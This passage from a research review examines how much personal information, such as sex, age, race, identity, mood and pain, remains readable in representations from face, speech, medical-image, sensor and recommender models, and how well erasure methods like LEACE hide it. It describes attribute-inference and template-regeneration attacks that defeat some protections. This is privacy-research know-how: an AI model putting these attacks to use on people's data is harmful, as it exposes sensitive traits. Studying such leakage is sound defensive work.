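*Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar co-wrote, cast doubt on part of this study. It repeated the experiments on age and gender, using the network that detects mentions. Without censoring, the attacker guessed age with 67.9 per cent accuracy and gender with 56.8 per cent on tweets from the same collection by authors it had not trained on. Its accuracy fell to between 50 and 52 per cent on other collections of tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts.

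Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned associations specific to one collection, such as a topic that happened to be popular with one age group. The encoder was trained only on tweets, which may explain some of the attack's failure on hotel reviews, but the gender attack also failed on two new collections of tweets. These results make it much harder to say that the network encodes gender in any general sense. They are less reassuring about privacy, because an attacker may well have labelled examples from the same collection as the victim's text. The follow-up did not retest race, and dialect differences give an attacker clues to race that should carry over better to new collections.

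### Linear erasure and its limits

Another approach edits the finished representation instead of retraining the network. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that removes an attribute completely, but only against attackers who use a linear probe.

1. Rescale the representations so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated.
2. Find the direction that leads from the average of one group to the average of the other, and delete every representation's component along it.
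3. Undo the rescaling.

The two groups now have the same average representation, so any linear probe gives them the same average score and can do no better than giving everyone the same answer. Of all linear edits with this property, LEACE changes the representations least on average. In He and colleagues' experiments, it deleted one direction out of 768.

Groups can have equal averages and still be easy to tell apart. For example, suppose a representation consists of two fair bits and the attribute is whether they differ. Both groups have the average (0.5, 0.5), so LEACE changes nothing, and a small neural network can still predict the attribute perfectly.

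Results on real faces are much the same. He and colleagues applied LEACE to representations of celebrity photographs from four general-purpose image encoders, for 85 pairs of attributes. They measured the attack by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the attribute scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE. On new people it scored about 0.54 to 0.55, but a small neural network scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

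Hiding an attribute from all attackers is harder. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls this "largely an open problem", and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that existing methods have limited guarantees. Some methods apply a fixed nonlinear function to the representation and then use linear erasure on the result. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against attackers who use a linear model after that same transformation.

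Their own method, Obliviator, retrains an encoder in many small steps. Each step reduces a measure of dependence between the representation and the attribute which, with suitable settings, is zero only if the two are fully independent. Obliviator kept more task accuracy at every level of erasure than the earlier methods they tested, and erasure reduced accuracy less when the representations came from more capable language models. A large loss of accuracy from removing an attribute may therefore reflect how a particular network mixes the attribute with other information, as well as what the task needs.

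As He and colleagues prove, when the task and the attribute are associated, no method can produce a representation that keeps a linear signal for the task while hiding the attribute from linear probes both in the whole population and among people with the same task label. Their chest X-rays show why. About 88 per cent of the images with a chest tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without a tube. Suppose a linear score for the diagnosis is higher by d, on average, for images with a collapsed lung than for images without one, whether or not there is a tube. In an uncensored representation with no other trace of the tube, the average score would then be 0.88d − 0.11d = 0.77d higher for images with a tube than for those without.

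LEACE forces the two averages to be equal. If d stays the same, this requires lowering the score of every image with a tube by 0.77d relative to images without one. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the score can then be used to tell who has a tube. It also becomes worse at finding collapsed lungs, because treated patients score too low. In the experiment, LEACE reduced the AUROC of a linear probe for the diagnosis from 0.907 to 0.731.

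He and colleagues then erased only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis. The diagnostic score recovered to 0.865, and their strongest attacker could detect the tube among such patients no more easily than after ordinary LEACE. Ordinary LEACE had therefore reduced accuracy mostly by hiding information that the diagnosis itself reveals. Researchers who test whether a task needs an attribute by censoring it across the whole population can likewise mistake an association with the label for a need for the attribute.

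### Face-recognition embeddings

Unlike the FaceScrub gender classifier, a face-recognition network has to produce similar representations for two photographs of the same person and different ones for different people. A border gate or a phone stores one such representation, called a template, for each enrolled person and compares new photographs with it.

*Beyond Identity* (Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues, 2020) tested how many of 113 attributes a classifier could predict from face templates made by two well-known networks, FaceNet and ArcFace. No person appeared in both the training and test sets. On celebrity photographs, balanced accuracy with ArcFace was 98.4 per cent for sex, 90.6 for glasses, 83.6 for being young and 71.7 for smiling, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. FaceNet templates revealed slightly more, with 80.1 per cent for smiling. The paper also cites earlier research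 that recovered head direction and whether the picture came from a photograph or a video.

They classed 74 of the 113 attributes as predictable. That count is generous, because for 35 of them accuracy passed 90 per cent only on the half of the photographs about which the classifier was most confident. The attributes are also correlated. Hardly any men in the celebrity photographs wear lipstick, so much of the 91.4 per cent accuracy for lipstick may come from detecting the person's sex.

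Terhörst and colleagues were surprised that hairstyles, beards and accessories were easier to predict than the shape of the face, because face recognition is meant to work whatever people wear. But training may reward the network for encoding glasses, since they help identify someone who wears them in most photographs. Smiles and the angle of the head are better examples of information that recognition doesn't need, because they vary between photographs of the same person and make matching harder.

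Sex is different because it isn't strictly surplus for this task. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, point out that a template that identifies a person with certainty also determines that person's recorded sex. Removing all information about sex would therefore make the template less accurate at identifying people, so the practical aim is to stop an attacker from inferring the sex of strangers.

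In their recent measurements, the strongest of four kinds of attacker inferred gender from ordinary ArcFace templates with 96.0 per cent balanced accuracy. It inferred ethnicity, in four groups, with 90.0 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. LEACE reduced a linear attacker's accuracy on gender from 65.1 to 48.0 per cent but left a neural network's at 96 per cent.

Öztürk and colleagues developed a method, also called TEMPER, that compresses the templates during adversarial training. Hiding gender made the system considerably worse at recognising genuine matches. At a threshold that let through one false match in a thousand, it accepted 97.6 per cent of genuine matches without protection, and 82.4 per cent when gender prediction was close to chance (at most 52.5 per cent accuracy). The best earlier method accepted 76.7 per cent.

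Some of the protection comes from compression alone. Reducing the templates from 512 dimensions to the 22 directions in which they vary most, without regard to gender, lowered the attack on gender to 58.4 per cent, with 82.3 per cent of genuine matches accepted. TEMPER's training against gender therefore added about six points of protection at nearly the same matching accuracy.

The opponent used in training was again an unreliable guide to what an attacker could recover. In one variant of TEMPER, its accuracy never exceeded 51.8 per cent, while a separately trained attacker always reached at least 62.2. Accuracy on ethnicity also depended on the attacker's training data. In one setting, it rose from 36.2 to 53.4 per cent when the attacker trained on faces from the same collection as the test faces. Attacks on templates can also go beyond classification. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) reports regenerating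 faces from templates that privacy systems had protected, with features such as skin colour, age and gender still visible.

### Whether overlearning is intrinsic

Song and Shmatikov state in their abstract that overlearning is intrinsic to some tasks, but in their conclusion they write only that it "may be". They suggest that perhaps no set of features lets a network determine the gender of a face accurately without also revealing race or identity.

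This claim is hard to defend for the last layer. The task needs only the probability that the label is "woman", which might reveal a little about race but would be of little use for picking one person out of 500. Two censoring methods failed to reduce the representation to this minimum, but that is evidence about those methods, and later work on erasure shows that the results depend heavily on the method.

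The claim is more plausible for earlier layers. Song and Shmatikov found that the first layers of gender classifiers and of networks trained to recognise race or identity learned very similar features early in training. Edges, patches of skin and the outline of the hair are useful for almost any question about a face. Song and Shmatikov also suspect that varied training data encourages general features, because a gender classifier trained on photographs of 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of photographs of 50 people.

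If general features in the early layers are unavoidable, designers who split a network between a phone and a server face a trade-off. A phone that computes the final probability itself reveals very little, but it does all the work the server was supposed to do. With an earlier split, the phone does less work but sends more general features.

The evidence that censoring must fail is mixed, even for the early layers. Song and Shmatikov censored identity in the FaceScrub gender classifier, one layer at a time, and tried to re-purpose each censored network to identify people. At the strongest setting, censoring the first layer reduced the classifier to guessing gender. At the weakest, it lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points, and networks re-purposed from any of that classifier's layers were at most half a point better at identifying people than networks trained from scratch. Song and Shmatikov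 did not report a direct attack on those censored early layers, so a determined adversary might still have found identity there.

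## Mood, health and identity in voice, sensor and medical-image models

Song and Shmatikov's networks differed in task, data and design, so comparing them cannot show why some revealed more than others. With speech models, researchers can make a cleaner comparison by tuning copies of one trained network for different tasks and probing every copy with the same recordings.

### One speech model, three kinds of training

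Shen and colleagues studied wav2vec2, a 12-layer speech model first trained on 960 hours of audiobooks without transcripts. They compared the original model, a version tuned to transcribe speech, and a version they tuned themselves to identify the speaker.

For each version, a linear probe was trained to identify the speaker from the representation of a slice of sound about 25 milliseconds long. In the original model, the probe's balanced accuracy rose from 44 per cent before the first layer to 70 per cent at the third, fell to about 46 per cent in the middle layers, and reached 94.5 per cent at the last. Identity also became easier to read towards the last layers of the speaker-naming version. It became harder to read with depth only in the transcription version, where the probe still beat the majority baseline at every layer, although that baseline is only about 0.4 per cent.

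The task explains this pattern well. A transcript should be the same whoever says the sentence, so layers near the output have no use for the speaker's identity. Earlier layers may use it, because interpreting a vowel depends partly on what the voice is like.

A slice of sound contains little information about the speaker by itself. When Shen and colleagues gave a linear classifier 25 acoustic measurements of a slice, including pitch and loudness, it identified the speaker correctly 6 per cent of the time. Accuracy was 95 per cent when the classifier used the last layer of the original model. Each layer combines information from across the recording, so the representation of each slice includes cues about the speaker from the whole sentence. An untrained network would mix the slices too, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from training.

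The speaker's identity was easy to read from the original model, but it accounted for little of what the representations contained. When Shen and colleagues predicted the representations from known features, leaving out the speaker increased the error less than leaving out the speech sounds or the acoustic measurements, and it mattered even less in the transcription version. In the upper layers of the speaker-naming version, the prediction explained almost none of the variation without the speaker's identity, while leaving out the speech sounds made hardly any difference. A probe could still recognise speech sounds from those layers with some success, although naming a speaker doesn't require knowing which sounds they are making.

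The result for the speaker-naming version may not apply to new voices. Shen and colleagues tuned it on the same 100-hour collection they used for the probes, so it had learned to tell those speakers apart. They also examined a speaker-naming model tuned on a different collection. Its representations looked much like the original model's, which they suggest could be due to the unfamiliar recordings or a different tuning procedure.

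### Naming a known voice and recognising a stranger

In a closed-set test, researchers train a probe on recordings of a fixed list of people, then test whether it can identify which of them is speaking in a new recording. The results overstate how well someone could identify strangers.

The correct speaker is always on the list of candidates, so the probe never has to reject an unfamiliar voice. It has also been trained on labelled examples of every speaker, so it only has to find some difference among them. That difference may not be in the voice at all, because audiobook readers typically record at home and the probe can identify them partly by their microphone or room.

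Identifying a stranger is harder, because the number of false matches grows with the number of people searched. A system that wrongly matches two different voices one time in a thousand will produce about ten false matches when it compares a recording with 10,000 other people, even if it also finds the right person.

Rahul, Shruthi B. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, probed Gemma-4-12B, a general-purpose Google model that feeds short pieces of sound directly into a 48-layer language model. At layer 6, a linear probe picked the right speaker out of 462 with 99.7 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 1.6 per cent by layer 24 and 0.4 per cent at the last layer, compared with 0.2 per cent for guessing. They caution that the layer-6 result shows that known speakers can be told apart, not that the model can recognise unseen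 ones.

The speaker's sex remained almost perfectly readable through the last layer, where the probe scored 0.998 on a measure that gives both sexes equal weight. At that layer, the probe named speakers about as accurately as someone who knew only their sex. Such a person could guess the same man for every male voice and the same woman for every female voice, and would be right 2 times in 462, or 0.4 per cent of the time.

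This doesn't prove that everything else about the voice was gone. The probe had only eight recordings of each speaker to learn from, and a linear probe could still recover 24 per cent of the variation in pitch from the last layer. But the contrast is large, perhaps partly because identifying one person out of 462 takes almost nine bits of information, while identifying sex takes at most one.

A proper test of whether an encoder can identify strangers uses people who were left out of its training and compares their representations directly. *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues, 2026) tested an encoder for photographs of the retina in this way, on eyes it had not seen in training. Given a new photograph, the encoder ranked the correct eye first 99.7 per cent of the time among about 4,400 eyes from the same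 Dutch study. It did so about 97 per cent of the time on British and American collections that it had not been trained on. The encoder was built to identify eyes, so these results do not show whether encoders trained for other tasks also retain identity.

### Mood in the voice

Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, was trained mainly on recordings paired with transcripts, so a speaker's mood is incidental to its training task. In *Is Text All You Need?*, Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether emotion could be predicted from Whisper's representations, using 2,063 recordings by 132 speakers. They averaged the representations over each recording and trained a linear classifier on the averages to choose among emotions such as angry, happy, sad and neutral. No speaker appeared in both the training and test sets. The classifier was right 57.6 per cent of the time, compared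 with 23.7 per cent for always choosing the most common emotion.

They obtained a higher figure, 63.3 per cent, from a component they had built to connect Whisper to a language model. For each short stretch of speech, the component selects 16 tokens from the language model's vocabulary and passes on a weighted average of their embeddings. The probe's only input was how often each token was selected. The most frequent tokens were unrelated fragments such as "CSS" and "foundation", and words for emotions appeared among the selected tokens in only 0.08 per cent of cases, so the component had in effect developed its own code for emotion rather than naming it.

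That figure is not evidence of incidental retention, though, because Hsu and colleagues trained the component on emotion labels. The component's training set also included other recordings by the same speakers. Whisper's own weights stayed frozen, so only the 57.6 per cent bears on what a speech recogniser retains.

Even that figure needs careful interpretation. The recordings came from eight collections with different mixes of emotions. CREMA-D has no surprised speech, for example, while ESD has plenty. A probe that recognised the collection from its sound quality could therefore rule out some emotions without detecting any in the voice, even when tested on new speakers. Most of the emotion was also acted, and actors tend to make emotions more obvious than people do in conversation. Whisper's transcripts also include punctuation, and tone of voice can help to place a question mark or an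 exclamation mark, so the task may need a little of what the probe detects.

The evidence on mood is weaker for networks that recognise speakers. Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, probed five encoders trained only to judge whether two recordings come from the same speaker. The probes identified emotion with 90 to 94 per cent accuracy. But about 84 per cent of the recordings came from collections in which every recording was labelled "neutral", so always answering "neutral" would score at least that high. The same speakers also appeared in the training and test sets, so a probe could score well just by recognising speakers whose recordings were all neutral.

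Chiu and colleagues' results for sex, pitch and tempo are more useful because the team compared the speaker encoders with 11 general-purpose speech models on the same recordings. Probes identified sex with about 99 per cent accuracy from both kinds of model. They classified pitch as low, normal or high with 84 to 86 per cent accuracy from the speaker encoders and 92 to 94 per cent from the general models. The gap was wider for tempo, with accuracy of about 68 per cent from the speaker encoders and 85 to 88 per cent from the general models.

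A person's sex rarely changes between recordings, so it helps tell speakers apart. Typical pitch helps too, but speaking speed varies more from one recording to the next. The gaps therefore fall in the order one would expect if training for speaker recognition discarded some of the information the task didn't require. The two kinds of model also differ in design and training data, so the task may not be the only cause.

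### Pain that the model encodes but does not use

Pain is a useful test case because researchers can record people in pain without having them mention it. *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) used recordings of 51 people, many of whom had a hand in ice-cold water. The participants sometimes read out sentences unrelated to pain and sometimes said how much pain they felt. When they read the unrelated sentences, only the sound of their voices could reveal pain.

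Seven language models that accept audio did no better than chance on the neutral sentences, with balanced accuracy between 48 and 50 per cent. When people stated their pain, the same models scored between 89 and 99.7 per cent.

Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model from Alibaba, retained some information about pain from speakers' voices. On ten speakers left out of training, their best probe scored 74.1 per cent at the first block of the audio encoder, and the signal faded steadily through the rest of the encoder and the language model. By contrast, pain that people put into words became easier to detect through the encoder, until probes could identify it almost perfectly, and it stayed that easy to detect afterwards. A second model, Kimi-Audio, behaved similarly.

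Both models' encoders started as copies of Whisper. Li and colleagues suggest that training focused on transcription and content leads a model to capture more of the words and less of how the voice sounds. This agrees with what happened to speaker identity in the transcription version of wav2vec2.

The pain probe can also be compared with a classifier that used 88 standard acoustic measurements of the input, adjusted for each speaker's usual voice. The classifier scored 65.7 per cent and the probe scored higher, but when the task was to tell mild, moderate and severe pain apart, the probe scored slightly lower (45.0 per cent, compared with 47.1). With only ten test speakers, neither difference is very secure. The signal was strongest close to the input, so the simplest explanation is that the sound already contained information about pain and later layers gradually discarded it, rather than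 that the model inferred who was in pain.

Fading only partly explains why the models failed, because Qwen2.5-Omni also couldn't use some of the information it retained to answer questions. Pitch was one of the signs of pain in the recordings, and a probe could recover about half of its variation even from the model's final layers. Yet when Li and colleagues played the model two versions of a recording, one with exaggeratedly high pitch and one with low, it could not reliably identify which was higher.

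Gemini 3.1 Pro failed at a later step. It always identified the higher-pitched of two recordings and could usually identify the louder one. But when it had to choose which of two recordings by the same person was made in more pain, it was right 52 per cent of the time. Adding the acoustic measurements to the prompt as text raised this to 82 per cent, and giving it the text without the recording raised it to 89 per cent. So the model could hear at least some of these cues and could infer pain from written measurements, but it did not combine these abilities.

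### Wearable sensors

The richest representations of health come from models built to represent health. *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025) describes an Apple model trained on 15 million weeks of data from about 162,000 users of Apple watches and phones. Each week consists of hourly values for 27 measurements, such as step count, heart rate, walking speed and body mass. Training rewarded the model for giving similar embeddings to different weeks from the same person.

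Linear probes then predicted 57 facts about people's health and background from the embeddings. They predicted age with an average error of 3.67 years and sex with an AUROC of 0.999. Combining the embeddings with those of an earlier Apple model, which reads the pulse through an optical sensor, cut the age error to 2.46 years. The combined embeddings also predicted whether a user was pregnant in a given week, with an AUROC of 0.921.

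These results are not evidence about narrow tasks, because Erturk and colleagues built the model to predict as many aspects of health as possible. They chose among candidate designs by how well the embeddings predicted age, which makes age close to a training goal. Some of the 27 measurements also come from formulas that already use the person's age and sex. Body mass is itself one of the inputs, so finding it in the embedding would not show that it can be inferred from behaviour.

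For many of the predictions, simple summaries of the inputs work nearly as well as embeddings. Erturk and colleagues trained a linear model to predict 47 medical conditions and medications from the average and spread of each measurement, plus age, sex and body mass index. The embeddings did better on 39 of them, but the median improvement was only 0.017 in AUROC.

Passing illness is a more surprising case because the training objective rewards whatever stays the same from week to week. A respiratory infection does not, and if anything it makes two weeks from the same person harder to match. Yet a probe on the embeddings recognised weeks of infection with an AUROC of 0.749, compared with 0.632 for the simple summaries. The model therefore retained some information that had no obvious use in training. Similarly, Terhörst and colleagues found that face-recognition templates reveal smiles.

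### Race, age and sex in medical scans

The same distinction between intended and incidental breadth applies to chest scans. *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (Zheng, Jacobs and Parekh, 2024) probed a general-purpose Google encoder that turns a three-dimensional CT scan into 1,408 numbers. The scans came from a lung-cancer screening trial, and no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. Sex was predictable from these numbers with 99.3 per cent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.998.

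Zheng and colleagues' best probe predicted age with a typical error of 3.8 years, which they count as excellent, but it explained only about 44 per cent of the variation in age. Everyone in the trial was between 55 and 74, so guessing the average age for everybody would give a typical error of about 5.1 years. Apple's average error of 3.67 years is more impressive because its participants included adults of all ages.

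For race, the AUROC was 0.878 but the accuracy only 0.471, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that the embeddings did not predict race accurately. The accuracy figure is the average over three groups: 98.9 per cent for White patients' scans, 24.8 per cent for Asian patients' and 17.6 per cent for Black patients'. A probe that always predicted "White" would score 0.333 on this measure.

The two figures differ because about 94 per cent of the scans were of White patients, so a probe trained on them predicts another race only when the evidence is strong. Suppose that 3 per cent of patients are Black and that something in a scan multiplies the odds of this by ten. The probability is still only about 24 per cent, so the probe predicts "White", and a score based on its predicted labels does not reflect the evidence in the scan. AUROC measures how the probe ranks scans, without using a cut-off. The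 probe ranked a Black patient's scan above a non-Black patient's 86 per cent of the time, so the embeddings reveal something about race. An adversary who wanted a list of patients likely to be Black could take those with the highest scores.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that race may be harder to infer because it has no direct anatomical counterpart in a scan. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that their data can't settle it. Scanner differences could also contribute to the ranking if the trial's hospitals served different populations.

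Researchers have mainly used chest X-rays to test whether diagnostic networks use race. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that networks could learn to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, including degraded images in which clinical experts could not see it. Because they trained the networks on race labels, their result shows that the images contain information about race, but not how much of it a network trained only to detect disease retains or uses.

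In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker and colleagues concluded that being able to predict race from a disease-detection network's representations is not enough to show that the network uses race in diagnosis. The test for this involves freezing the network, replacing its output layer and training the new layer to predict race.

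Suppose two networks have the same last representation of an X-ray, consisting of two numbers: d, which measures signs of disease, and r, which differs between racial groups. One network computes its diagnostic score as 2d and the other as 2d + r. A probe predicts race equally well from both representations, but only the second network's output layer uses r.

Inspecting only the output layer can miss a model's use of race, because an earlier layer might have used race to compute the output layer's inputs. A difference in average scores between groups may reflect differences in age or in how many people are ill. Glocker and colleagues therefore combined several methods. They resampled the test patients to make the groups comparable in such respects, which removed part of the difference in error rates between groups. They also trained networks to predict disease, sex and race together, and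 examined whether the directions in the representation that separated healthy from sick patients also separated racial groups. Shared directions would be a reason for concern, while separate directions would suggest that the diagnosis relied little on race.

### A retinal encoder that reveals little about age and sex

The retinal encoder shows that rich images don't always lead to revealing representations. Vargas Quiros and colleagues trained it on 227,004 photographs to match pictures of the same eye, using a method from face recognition. Linear probes trained on its 512-number embeddings predicted age and sex only weakly, with AUROCs well below those of networks trained to predict them from such photographs. The photographs therefore contain much more information about age and sex than the probes could get from the embeddings.

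The training makes this less surprising. Some people had returned for photographs over as many as 32 years, so the encoder had to match images of the same eye taken many years apart, and signs of age would make that harder. Each person's left and right eyes also counted as separate identities. Age and sex can't help to tell those two eyes apart, but the pattern of blood vessels can, and it differs even between identical twins.

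Ethnicity was the easiest attribute to predict, although about 97 per cent of the participants were of European descent. Vargas Quiros and colleagues suspect that the encoder uses retinal pigmentation, which is stable over time and associated with ethnicity. Among diseases, the strongest association was with age-related macular degeneration, perhaps because its lesions make an eye distinctive. In both cases, the encoder may have retained personal information because it helped with matching.

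The weak results for age and sex are only partly reassuring, because the probes were linear. A stronger probe might recover much more, as one did from Öztürk and colleagues' face-recognition templates. However, the researchers split the data by eye rather than by person, so one of a person's eyes could be in the probe's training set and the other in its test set. This would tend to make the predictions look more accurate than they are.

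### How the task, depth and attribute interact

Whether an attribute helps with the training task is a fairly good guide to how much of it remains, but there are exceptions.

| Study | Training task | Attribute | Would it help? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Transcribing speech | Speaker's identity | In early layers, perhaps | Harder to read with depth |
| Chiu and colleagues | Recognising speakers | Sex | Yes | About 99 per cent accuracy |
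| Chiu and colleagues | Recognising speakers | Tempo | Only a little | About 68 per cent, against 85 to 88 in general models |
| Vargas Quiros and colleagues | Matching photographs of an eye | Age | No | Weakly predictable |
| Erturk and colleagues | Matching weeks from one person | Passing infection | No | AUROC 0.749, against 0.632 from simple summaries |

Only the first row comes from a comparison that changed the task but kept the starting network the same. In the other rows, differences in data and design could explain some of the pattern. The judgements about what would help are also easier to make after seeing the results, so they would be more convincing if researchers wrote them down first.

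A layer's depth alone does not determine how easily a speaker's identity can be read from it. Identity became harder to read in later layers of the transcription version of wav2vec2 and of Gemma, both of which turn sound into text, but it was easiest to read at the last layer of the original wav2vec2. Chiu and colleagues found that in several of the larger general-purpose speech models, identity became harder to read in the middle layers and then easier again. In the larger version of wav2vec2, layer 19 of 24 revealed the most about the speaker.

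A phone would therefore probably reveal less about who is speaking if it sent a company numbers from a late layer of a transcription network rather than an early one. Those numbers might still reveal the speaker's sex, which remained detectable through all 48 layers of Gemma.

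## Personal attributes in the user embeddings of recommender systems

The encoders discussed so far compute a representation from a photograph, a recording or a text. Many recommender systems instead store a separate list of numbers for each user, called a user embedding or user vector, and training adjusts those numbers directly until they predict what that user likes. Because a user embedding is meant to describe a person's taste, it is hard to say which facts about the person the task doesn't need.

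### How a recommender learns a vector for each user

The standard method is matrix factorisation. The system starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each film. Most cells are empty, because nobody has rated more than a small share of the films. The system gives user i a vector u_i and film j a vector v_j, and predicts the missing ratings with

predicted rating = m + b_i + c_j + u_i · v_j

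Here m is the average rating, b_i is an offset for how generously the user rates, and c_j is an offset for how popular the film is. The last term multiplies each number in the user's vector by the matching number in the film's vector and adds up the results. Training chooses the vectors and offsets together to minimize the squared errors on the known ratings plus a penalty for large vectors. *Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013) found that vectors of 20 numbers worked best for its film ratings.

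Suppose the average rating is 3, all the offsets are zero, and each vector is a single number. There are two romances and two war films. Half the users rate romances 4 and war films 2, and the other half do the reverse. Training can reproduce every rating by assigning 1 to the romances and the users who prefer them, and −1 to the war films and the users who prefer those. If a user who prefers romances hasn't rated one of the war films, the system predicts a rating of 3 + 1 × (−1) = 2.

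The table doesn't record gender. But suppose that three of the four women prefer romances and three of the four men prefer war films. Someone who guesses "woman" for each user with a 1 and "man" for each user with a −1 will be right about six of the eight people. The number represents taste, but it also helps predict gender because taste and gender are correlated. *Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering* (2020) gives an example from social media, where liking the Barbie doll page typically correlates with gender.

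### How much the vectors reveal

Most tests use MovieLens-1M, which contains about a million film ratings by 6,040 people who also stated their gender and age. Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, trained a recommender on the ratings alone and then probed its user vectors. With vectors of 50 numbers, the probe predicted gender with 77.8 per cent accuracy, in a dataset where 71.7 per cent of users are men. It identified the correct age band out of seven 44.9 per cent of the time, compared with 34.7 per cent for always choosing the largest band.

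In *RAID*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested three common types of recommender on several datasets, using a small neural network as the attacker. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, with ranges covering the three recommenders.

| Data | Attribute | Guessing | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M (films) | Gender | 50 | 70–75 |
| MovieLens-1M | Age, three bands | 33 | 57–62 |
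| LFM-2B (music) | Gender | 50 | 62–68 |
| LFM-2B | Age, three bands | 33 | 33–34 |
| Last.fm-360K (music) | Gender | 50 | 71–73 |
| Last.fm-360K | Age, three bands | 33 | 54–58 |

The attack on age failed completely on LFM-2B but worked fairly well on the other music dataset, Last.fm-360K. Part of the reason may be that LFM-2B has only about 28 recorded interactions per item, compared with about 545 in Last.fm-360K, so its vectors are based on less evidence. But the attacker could still infer gender from the LFM-2B vectors, so sparse data can't be the whole explanation.

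An attacker doesn't need many labelled examples. On MovieLens, an attacker who knew the gender of 20 per cent of the users predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of 71 per cent, and knowing it for 80 per cent raised this only to 76. Federated learning, which trains the recommender while keeping people's ratings on their own devices, doesn't help much either. *FedAU2* (2025) reports that federated recommenders also encode attributes such as gender and age in their user embeddings.

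### What the ratings reveal without a recommender

An attacker who has people's film ratings can infer their gender without the user embeddings, as Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis (2012) showed in *BlurMe*. Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019), in *BlurM(or)e*, report that this attack was 80.2 per cent accurate on MovieLens. Their own reproduction reached 76 per cent, or 81 per cent after they rescaled the ratings.

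The user vectors therefore reveal no more about gender than a simple classifier can get from the ratings, but they retain much of that information. The ratings classifier, which uses each user's row of 3,706 films, beats the majority baseline by 8.5 percentage points. Resheff and colleagues' probe used vectors of only ten numbers, chosen to predict taste, and beat the baseline by 5.3 points, about 60 per cent of the ratings classifier's gain. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different classifiers and different splits of the data.

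A user's vector also depends on other users' ratings, so when someone has rated only a few films, their vector could be more informative than those ratings alone. Bhagat and colleagues' results suggest this. They gave each film separate offsets for men and women, learned from users who had disclosed their gender, and inferred a new user's gender from which offsets better explained their ratings. With complete rating histories, this method had an AUROC of 0.827 for gender, compared with 0.865 for an ordinary classifier applied to the raw ratings. With only a few ratings, it performed much better than the classifier. However, it used gender labels in training, so it doesn't test what ordinary user vectors retain.

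Recommenders often ask new users to rate a few films. Bhagat and colleagues considered a dishonest recommender that would choose the films whose ratings would best reveal users' gender. In their simulations, this hardly affected the quality of the recommendations, so users would have had difficulty noticing.

Recommendations reveal less about users than user embeddings do. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, tried to infer gender from the 20 films a system recommended to each MovieLens user. A neural network given only which films were on the list was right 68 to 71 per cent of the time, no better than always answering "man". With the recommender's film embeddings, it reached about 74 per cent. Their best result, 76.4 per cent, also required the rating histories of 90 per cent of the users.

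### Is information about taste surplus?

In the example with romances and war films, the user's number is exactly what the system needs to predict ratings. It also reveals gender, and no encoder could prevent that without making worse predictions. Gender is therefore not surplus, although the system has no use for gender as such. This is a case of fundamental leakage, because a recommender predicts the person's own behaviour, which reveals gender whether or not a recommender is involved.

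Resheff and colleagues try to prove that something like this holds for every useful recommender. Let V be an outcome, such as whether a user likes a film, let V̂ be the system's prediction, and let D be an attribute such as gender. Their theorem is

if I(V; V̂) > H(V|D), then I(V̂; D) > 0

H(V|D) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows the attribute. If the prediction and the attribute were independent, the amounts of information they each give about the outcome would add up to no more than the initial uncertainty about it. If the sum is larger, they can't be independent, so the prediction reveals something about the attribute. The user vector must reveal at least as much, because the system computes the prediction from it.

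The theorem is correct, but its condition is very hard to meet. Suppose people like half of all films, and knowing someone's gender lets you guess with 60 per cent accuracy whether they like a film. Gender then leaves about 0.97 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. The theorem applies only to a recommender that supplies more than 0.97 bits, which would have to be right about 99.7 per cent of the time. No real recommender comes close, so the theorem doesn't support Resheff and colleagues' conclusion that any meaningful recommender leaks personal attributes, although their experiments do show that their own recommender leaked them.

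The same experiments suggest that some of the personal information in the vectors wasn't needed for recommendation. Increasing the length of the vectors from 10 numbers to 50 raised the accuracy of the age probe from 41.3 to 44.9 per cent but made the recommendations worse. The share of users whose last film, withheld for testing, appeared among the top ten recommendations fell from 3.05 to 2.65 per cent. The longer vectors probably recorded more details of each person's history, including some that revealed age but didn't help to predict the next film.

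### Embeddings of films

Some recommenders now represent films and books with embeddings that a language model computes from their descriptions. *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) examined whether these embeddings reveal which item they stand for. Its results concern items, not users' personal attributes.

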